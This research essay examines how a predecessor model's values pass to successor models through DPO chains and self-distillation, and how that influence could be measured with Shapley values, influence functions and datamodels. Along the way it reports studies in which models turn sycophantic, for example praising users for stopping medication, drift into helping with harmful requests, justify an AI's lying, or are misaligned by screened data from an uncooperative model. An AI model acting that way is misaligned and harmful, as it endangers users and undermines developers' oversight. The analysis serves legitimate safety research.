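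Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural safeguard, presumably because a model that can barely write is of little use. This protection looks weaker for sycophancy, since models with amplified sycophancy became repetitive but stayed fluent, and they praised users for plans such as stopping their medication.

### Inheriting data and inheriting weights

A simplified calculation shows why continued DPO compounds. Let t be how far the predecessor has moved from the original model towards a trait. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the predecessor's responses from the original model's, so one round adds a push roughly proportional to t, say kt. The successor then ends up at

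t + kt, if it starts from the predecessor

kt, if it starts from the original model

With k = 0.5, a trait of strength 1 grows to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4 when the weights carry over, but shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, then about 0.13 when they don't. If k were above 1, the trait would grow even with a fresh start each time. This may explain the one exception Roe and colleagues report. With a large dataset and a learning rate that never fell, a trait grew despite the restarts, though only until the second round.

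The calculation also suggests why continuing from the predecessor's weights made little difference without DPO. A model already imitates its own outputs as well as any model could, so training on a fair sample of them doesn't push it in any direction on average. For a trait to grow, there must be some difference that training rewards.

That difference doesn't have to come from preference pairs. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to match the predictions they would make if the prompt also contained a harmless remark. The models refused or safely answered all the training prompts at the start, but gradually began helping with most harmful requests on a standard test. Each round continued from the previous round's weights, and the study didn't compare these models with ones that started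 afresh.

When a model starts from its predecessor's weights, it inherits parameters as well as data. It would have many of the predecessor's values even if it learned from none of the predecessor's outputs, and removing those outputs from the new training data would not reveal this inheritance. Finding the source of an inherited value would require searching the data that trained the predecessor, and possibly the data that trained the model before it. Later training may not erase such a value. For example, the Llama model kept its Republican lean even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers.

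Starting each round of training afresh does not always stop a trait from growing. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model for five rounds, each on biographies written by the previous round's model. They measured the gap between its accuracy at recognising men's and women's professions. The gap rose from 13.2 to 17.9 when each round started afresh, and to 19.4 when the weights carried over. When the biographies were generated another way, the gap was 18.9 with fresh starts and 13.5 with carried-over weights. But the model with carried-over weights had become worse at recognising professions overall, which may have hidden some of its bias.

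The contrast with the planted traits may arise because the original Qwen model already had some gender bias but no special interest in owls. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies a theory from research on human language, in which a chain of learners drifts towards what they were inclined to believe from the start. On this account, restarting would weaken traits the original model lacked and strengthen those it already had. The growth of an existing bias would then be partly due to the pretrained model, even though the growth appeared only after training on a predecessor's text.

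### Simple chains and real successors

Both main experiments used LoRA adapters, which make subliminal transfer easier to produce. All the models in each chain also started from the same pretrained model, whereas a real successor often starts from a new one. Roe and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in their supervised fine-tuning, but their DPO results come from a 4-billion-parameter model and at most a few hundred preference pairs per round. A love of owls or a habit of mentioning luck is also much simpler than honesty, which may mean different things in different situations.

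The biggest difference is probably that each model in these chains learned only from a single predecessor, while a real successor also learns from human text and other models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes training one model to imitate several specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding.

In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026), eight small models from six organisations wrote a shared pool of text in each of five generations, and each model then trained on it from its original weights. Microsoft's Phi-2 supplied between an eighth and nine tenths of the pool. Even at nine tenths, the other models' writing ended up no closer to Phi-2's than when all eight contributed equally. All the models drifted together towards a style with fewer common words such as "the" and "of", and Phi-2's larger share mainly slowed this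 drift. Replacing half the pool with human text also slowed it, leaving the models about 1.7 generations behind. The experiment measured style, and values might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that the largest supplier of data determines where later models end up.

Long chains can also magnify technical mistakes. In *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), a model trained repeatedly on its own text soon filled its outputs with the same few phrases. The cause was a setting that used the same random numbers for every prompt in every generation. Changing the random seed each generation almost eliminated the repetition, with the same model and training method. Without that comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken the repetition for a trait that the model had inherited and amplified.

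## Could a predecessor's share of a successor's values be measured?

A real successor usually learns from both people and several models, and its developer might want to know how much of its values came from one predecessor. Even with perfect measurements, this question has several correct answers, which can differ widely.

### Removing, adding and averaging

Suppose a developer trains four versions of a successor and scores how strongly each one expresses some value. The version trained on neither human data nor the predecessor's data scores 0. The version trained on only human data scores 40, the one trained on only the predecessor's data scores 60, and the one trained on both scores 70.

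If the developer removes the predecessor's data from the full mixture, the score falls from 70 to 40, so the predecessor accounts for 30 points, or 43% of the total. If the developer instead trains on the predecessor's data alone, the score is 60, or 86% of the total. The figures differ because the sources overlap, so together they produce 30 points less than the sum of what each produces alone.

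The Shapley value, unlike either of these calculations, divides the 70 points among the sources. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s for sharing the gains from cooperation. It averages a source's effect over every order in which the sources could be added. The predecessor's data adds 60 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 45, or 64% of the total.

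| Definition | Predecessor's data | Human data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed | 30 (43%) | 10 (14%) | 40 |
| Gain when added alone | 60 (86%) | 40 (57%) | 100 |
| Shapley value | 45 (64%) | 25 (36%) | 70 |

For n sources, the Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S runs through every set of the other sources, |S| is the number of sources in S, and v(S) is the score of a model trained on S. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the four properties that make the formula attractive, and no other rule has all four. The values add up to the whole effect, equivalent sources get equal values, a source that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for two tests can be added together.

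These are good properties for sharing out a payment, but a source's Shapley value may not match what would happen if that source were removed. If the score is 70 with either source or both, removing one changes nothing, yet each has a Shapley value of 35. The result also depends on how the data is divided into sources. If the developer lists the predecessor's answers and its preference labels separately, and either alone is enough for a score of 70, there are three equivalent sources instead of two. The predecessor's total share then rises from a half to two thirds, although the training data is the same.

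The best definition therefore depends on the decision it will inform. A developer considering dropping the predecessor's data needs to know the effect of removing it. A developer worried that the predecessor could pass on a value without any contribution from human data needs to know the effect of adding the predecessor's data alone.

### Scores that can change the answer

Removal effects and Shapley values are both semivalues. Each averages the changes in a score when data is added or removed, but with different weights. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that the choice of score can matter as much as the choice of weights. Reasonable changes to the score can shift credit between pieces of data even when the trained model stays the same.

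For example, a value might appear in 1% of answers with neither source, 10% with human data, 50% with the predecessor's data and 60% with both. The predecessor's Shapley share is 84% if the developer measures changes in percentage points and 72% if the developer uses log-odds, another standard measure of changes in probability.

Some scores don't support percentages. The Bradley-Terry scores that Sun and colleagues used for OLMo 3's values have no absolute zero, so one can calculate how far a source moved a value but not what fraction of it the source supplied. A source's share can also exceed 100% when other sources have opposite effects. If the predecessor's data raises a score by 60 points and human data lowers it by 20, the predecessor's share of the 40-point net increase is 150%.

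### The closest published measurement

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a predecessor's share of a successor's values. The closest is probably *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025), which calculates Shapley values for nine sources of preference data.

The obvious method is to train a model on every combination of sources, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 training runs, or 511 for nine sources. Tamine and colleagues needed only nine runs because of a property of DPO and similar methods. If training on one source at a time were perfect, each source would change the relative probabilities of two responses by a fixed factor, regardless of what the model had learned before. The probability that a model trained on a set S gives response y would then follow from the models trained on single sources:

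log p_S(y) = log p₀(y) + sum over i in S of [log pᵢ(y) − log p₀(y)] + constant

where p₀ is the model before preference training and pᵢ is the model trained only on source i. The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

Real training is imperfect, so the team also trained four base models on some combinations of three, six and nine sources, in different orders. The reconstruction errors and the effects of changing the order never exceeded twice the ordinary variation between runs with different random seeds.

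The Shapley values came from three reward models that rated the responses each combination would favour. Most sources with a large positive Shapley value under one reward model also had a positive one under the others, and several sources contributed almost nothing. But these reward models rate the general quality of a response, not the values it expresses. The nine sources are also collections of prompts rather than predecessors. The method could probably use a test of values instead of the reward models, if the test can score responses from a fixed list. Extending it to a full training pipeline would be harder, because the experiment with two groups' opinions showed that the order of DPO and reinforcement learning can matter a great deal.

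Other methods also reduce the amount of training needed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* estimates the average from 64 random orders instead of all of them. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which treats the languages in a pretraining corpus as the sources, adds up each language's effect on the loss at every step of a single training run. This requires far less computation, but it measures effects only within that run, and training without one of the languages would have gone differently.

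### Why adding up influence scores goes wrong

Adding up the influence-function scores of everything the predecessor supplied could avoid the extra training, but the total may be inaccurate. Influence functions estimate the effect of a very small change to the data, and a predecessor may have supplied half of it. Deng and colleagues note that methods for groups of examples often assume that the influence of individual examples can be added up.

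Suppose a model learns the mean of five 0s and five 10s, which is 5. According to the formula, removing one of the 10s would lower the mean by 0.5, so removing all five should lower it by 2.5. It actually falls by 5, to 0. The estimate is too small, again because the curvature term still describes the full dataset.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influence scores on logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. They mention dividing credit between data sources as one possible use. For groups containing up to a quarter of the training data, the summed scores ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of each group's effect. Such scores would show which of two sources matters more, but couldn't be used to calculate a share. In a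 separate task with training examples written by crowdworkers, a worker's total influence was unrelated to how many examples they had written.

The ranking can also fail when the examples in a group resemble one another, as a predecessor's outputs probably do. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested such groups on six combinations of dataset and model, some of which used small neural networks. On the harder combinations, summed influence had almost no correlation with the results of retraining.

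Their method, published in May 2026, adds a second term to the estimate. If δ is the total shift in the parameters that the formula predicts for the group, the output f changes by about

∇f · δ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ

where H_f describes how the output curves as the parameters change. The new term contains a contribution from every pair of examples in the group, so it can register that two examples do nearly the same job. It improved the correlation with retraining in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

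Heo and colleagues also used the method to pick 5% of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The average score on seven tasks was 66.9 with their selection, 63.0 with a random one and 57.3 with ordinary influence scores, which tend to pick many similar examples. But the correction is still local. In the example with the mean, the output is the parameter itself and has no curvature, so the new term is zero and the prediction remains 2.5.

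### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels handle large groups more directly. A datamodel is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's behaviour from a list of the data it was trained on. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the idea with image classifiers. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of 50,000 pictures, and fitted a separate formula for each test picture:

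predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_d z_d

Here z₁ is 1 if the first picture was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't, and θ₁ is that picture's estimated effect. On new random halves of the data, the predictions correlated with the actual results at over 0.99.

A datamodel describes a training procedure rather than a single finished model, because networks trained on the same data can behave differently. It can help a developer decide what to train a successor on, but it can't explain a quirk that appeared in only one run.

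The simple formula also gives each piece of data the same effect no matter what else is present. Fitted to the four versions of the successor, it would assign 45 points to the predecessor's data and 25 to human data, the same as their Shapley values, but it would miss each of the four scores by 7.5 points. With an added term that subtracts 30 points when both sources are present, the formula can fit all four scores exactly. Interactions like this probably matter more for a few large sources than for thousands of separate pictures.

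*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that can represent interactions among many groups of training data without a separate number for every combination. It multiplies together one simple factor for each group and adds up several such products. The team tested it on an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups of training data. Some groups taught the same step, while others taught steps that were useful only together. The team trained models on 1,024 of the roughly 17 million possible combinations. On new combinations, the standard datamodel had an error of 0.669 and the best version of the new method had an error of 0.071, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1.

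The improvement was smaller on a more ordinary task, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on facts about sports and music. The standard datamodel explained 58% of the variation in the results, and a single model of the new kind explained 67%. So it is worth allowing for interactions, but how much they matter depends on the task, and nobody has tested the method on values.

Researchers often judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score. They retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and have the method predict the outcome for each subset, usually by adding up the scores it gave the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, so a perfect ordering scores 1. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) used this test on language models with 50 million parameters. Its method, which penalises redundant examples, averaged 0.361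 and the next best scored 0.174, both far from 1 even for such small models. The score also measures only the order of the results, so a method that predicted exactly half of every effect would score 1 and still give the wrong contribution for every source.

Some methods assume that the effects of training data add up. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by learning small changes to a model's activations that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data, and it trains these changes to add together. In one example, a Qwen model justified an AI's lying as a way to protect privacy. The method traced the answer to both journalism about sentient AI and policy texts on data rights. If the model needed both kinds of text to reach that argument, separate scores for each would not show this.

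### What replaces the predecessor's data?

A predecessor's measured contribution to a successor's values depends on what, if anything, replaces the training data it wrote. Suppose a successor scores 70 on some value when a predecessor writes its demonstrations. It might score 40 if the developer deletes them, 55 if people write new ones and 68 if another company's model does. The predecessor's contribution would then be 30, 15 or 2 points. Its demonstrations may have had a large effect even if the difference is only 2 points, because the other company's model may have taught the same value.

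Deleting the data may also leave a model with so little post-training that it hardly acts as an assistant, as happened in one of Rosser and Lee's filtering runs.

The Shapley value always includes an extreme version of this comparison, with a model that has none of the sources. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a regression with 100 variables, which has no single solution when there are fewer than 100 records, so the analyst has to decide what such a small dataset would have produced. A language model without post-training poses a similar problem because it often gives no usable answer to score. If a developer scored the version with neither source at 20 instead of 0, the predecessor's Shapley share in the original example would rise from 64% to 70%, with the other models unchanged.

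Replacing data instead of deleting it avoids these failures, because every model gets a full training set. The most informative replacement data would probably come from a model that the same company trained to the same specification without using the predecessor. This would rule out the specification as the cause of any difference.

### Values the predecessor got from somewhere else

A predecessor may pass on a value that it learned from earlier data. Suppose it learned honesty from human essays and then wrote answers that taught honesty to its successor. Replacing the answers would show that they mattered, but the value would also have come from the essays. To measure the essays' effect through the predecessor, a developer would have to retrain the predecessor without them, have it write new answers and train another successor on those answers. The essays may also be in the successor's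 own pretraining data, where they could influence it directly. And if the successor starts from the predecessor's weights, replacing the answers would not measure what it inherits through the weights.

Biologists and philosophers have had a similar dispute over whether a trait can be divided into a share due to genes and a share due to environment. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that if two people lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks does not show who contributed more. In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted cases like the second with forces in physics, where each force has the same effect it would have alone, and the effects add up.

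Some of a predecessor's contributions work only in combination with other data. A preference label does nothing without two responses to compare, so there is no sensible way to divide a value between GPT-4o's grades and the responses it graded. Other contributions have effects that are closer to additive. If the scores in the first example had been 0, 40, 60 and 100, removing the predecessor's data would have lowered the score by 60 and adding it alone would have raised the score by 60, so the definitions would have agreed.

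Lewontin's argument does not rule out measuring differences. A farmer can measure how much a fertiliser raises a crop's yield in certain fields, even if nobody can say what fraction of a single plant is due to it. The result applies to the crops and fields in the trial. Similarly, a developer can measure how much a successor changes when another model takes the predecessor's role, as long as the result comes with a description of the other model and the rest of the training. How much the successor changes is usually a better question than what share of its values came from the predecessor.

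### A feasible experiment

The developer would first need to record where every piece of training data came from. The record would list the model or person who wrote each text, any model that rewrote or selected it, and, for each label and reward, the judge and all the responses it compared. Screening the content could not replace this record. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that data from an uncooperative model can pass safety screening and still misalign the model trained on it. The developer could use the record to measure how much data the predecessor supplied and to replace that data, but not to measure how much influence the data had. The record would also miss any of the predecessor's writing that had reached the web without a label identifying its source.

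The next step is to swap the sources in a small model. If the predecessor supplies synthetic documents, demonstrations, preference labels and rewards, each can come from either the predecessor or a replacement, which gives 16 combinations. With three random seeds for each combination, the experiment needs 48 training runs. These four sources enter after pretraining, so every run could start from the same pretrained model. That would cost much less than pretraining 48 models like Geodesic's, which would cost about $1.7 million.

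The 16 combinations would give exact Shapley values for the four sources, apart from random variation, without a datamodel or influence scores. They would also show how the sources interact. For instance, the predecessor's labels might matter only when its demonstrations are present, or either might be enough alone. The results would apply only to this pretrained model, this replacement and this order of training. Repeating the experiment with a second replacement would take another 45 runs, since the version that gets everything from the predecessor could be reused. If the results changed a lot, any single figure for the predecessor's contribution would be misleading.

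For rewards, the comparison would measure the total effect of changing the judge, including its effect on what the successor later learned from its own writing.

The developer would then measure the successors' values using more than one system prompt and several tests, including some that require the successors to act as well as state opinions. To check the method, the developer could plant a harmless value in the predecessor beforehand and see whether the experiment detects it. The tests would still measure only expressed values and could miss a value that nobody thought to look for.

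Every result should come with a confidence interval, because the random seed alone can move a score by several points. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, a comparison of two combinations with three runs each has a 95% interval of about ±8 points. Averaging over the whole experiment narrows the interval for a given source's average effect to about ±3 points, because 24 runs use the predecessor for that source and 24 use the replacement. This is precise enough to detect a large contribution, but not the smallest differences that teachers with opposing politics passed on through unrelated tasks. The choice of test questions would add some further uncertainty.

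Finally, the developer would have to check whether the results hold for larger models. Training a large model for each of the 16 combinations would probably be too expensive, but the developer might be able to afford a few, such as the version with everything from the predecessor and the version with nothing from it. Before training them, the developer should write down what the small models' results predict. If the predictions failed, the developer would know not to rely on small models. Correct predictions would be encouraging for models of the sizes tested, though larger ones could still learn more abstract lessons from the same data.

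### Identifying a predecessor afterwards

Outsiders can't run this experiment on a finished commercial model, but they can sometimes identify its teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this using only the models' answers. The method replaces each word with its part of speech and counts short sequences, such as an adjective followed by two nouns. It then compares the student's patterns with each candidate teacher's and corrects for some candidates resembling all the others.

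They tested it on twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek R1, mostly with reinforcement learning. The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all twelve models, on each of four sets of prompts. It also worked on most of the students the team had trained, and accepted none of the remaining candidates when the true teacher was missing from the list.

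This method identifies a source but doesn't measure how much the source contributed. Adding close relatives of the teacher to the list of candidates made the method much less accurate, and further supervised fine-tuning could hide the teacher completely. Failing to detect a teacher is therefore not evidence that the developer never used it.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) assigns each of a model's texts to the family of models whose writing it most resembles, and reports the percentage assigned to each family. The method assigned students of a GPT model to the GPT family whether they were built on Qwen or Llama. These percentages describe style, not shares of influence. A student can adopt a teacher's style without its opinions, as the Qwen model that called itself Claude did.

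### Choosing a method to suit a claim

Attribution methods often rank the same training data very differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), published in November, compares twelve methods on seven base models and five fine-tuning datasets. The methods use gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from text embeddings, and agreement between kinds of method was consistently low across models.

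They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. For methods of different kinds, accuracy was above 65% only when one used shared words and the other used text embeddings. The study doesn't establish which methods are correct, because it compares them with each other and not with the results of retraining.

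Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could exploit the disagreement by trying several methods and reporting the one that supports a desired claim. Diehl and Wilson raise a similar concern about semivalues and describe ways to search, with little computation, for a score that favours chosen data. Neither kind of manipulation requires false numbers. In the original example, a company that wanted to play down the predecessor's role could truthfully report 43%, and a critic could report 86%, also truthfully.

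The best protection is to choose the definition, the replacement data and the tests before seeing any results, and to check any attribution method against at least some retraining. A developer could also publish the score of every combination it trained, so that readers could calculate the share under whichever definition they preferred and see how much it depended on the definition.
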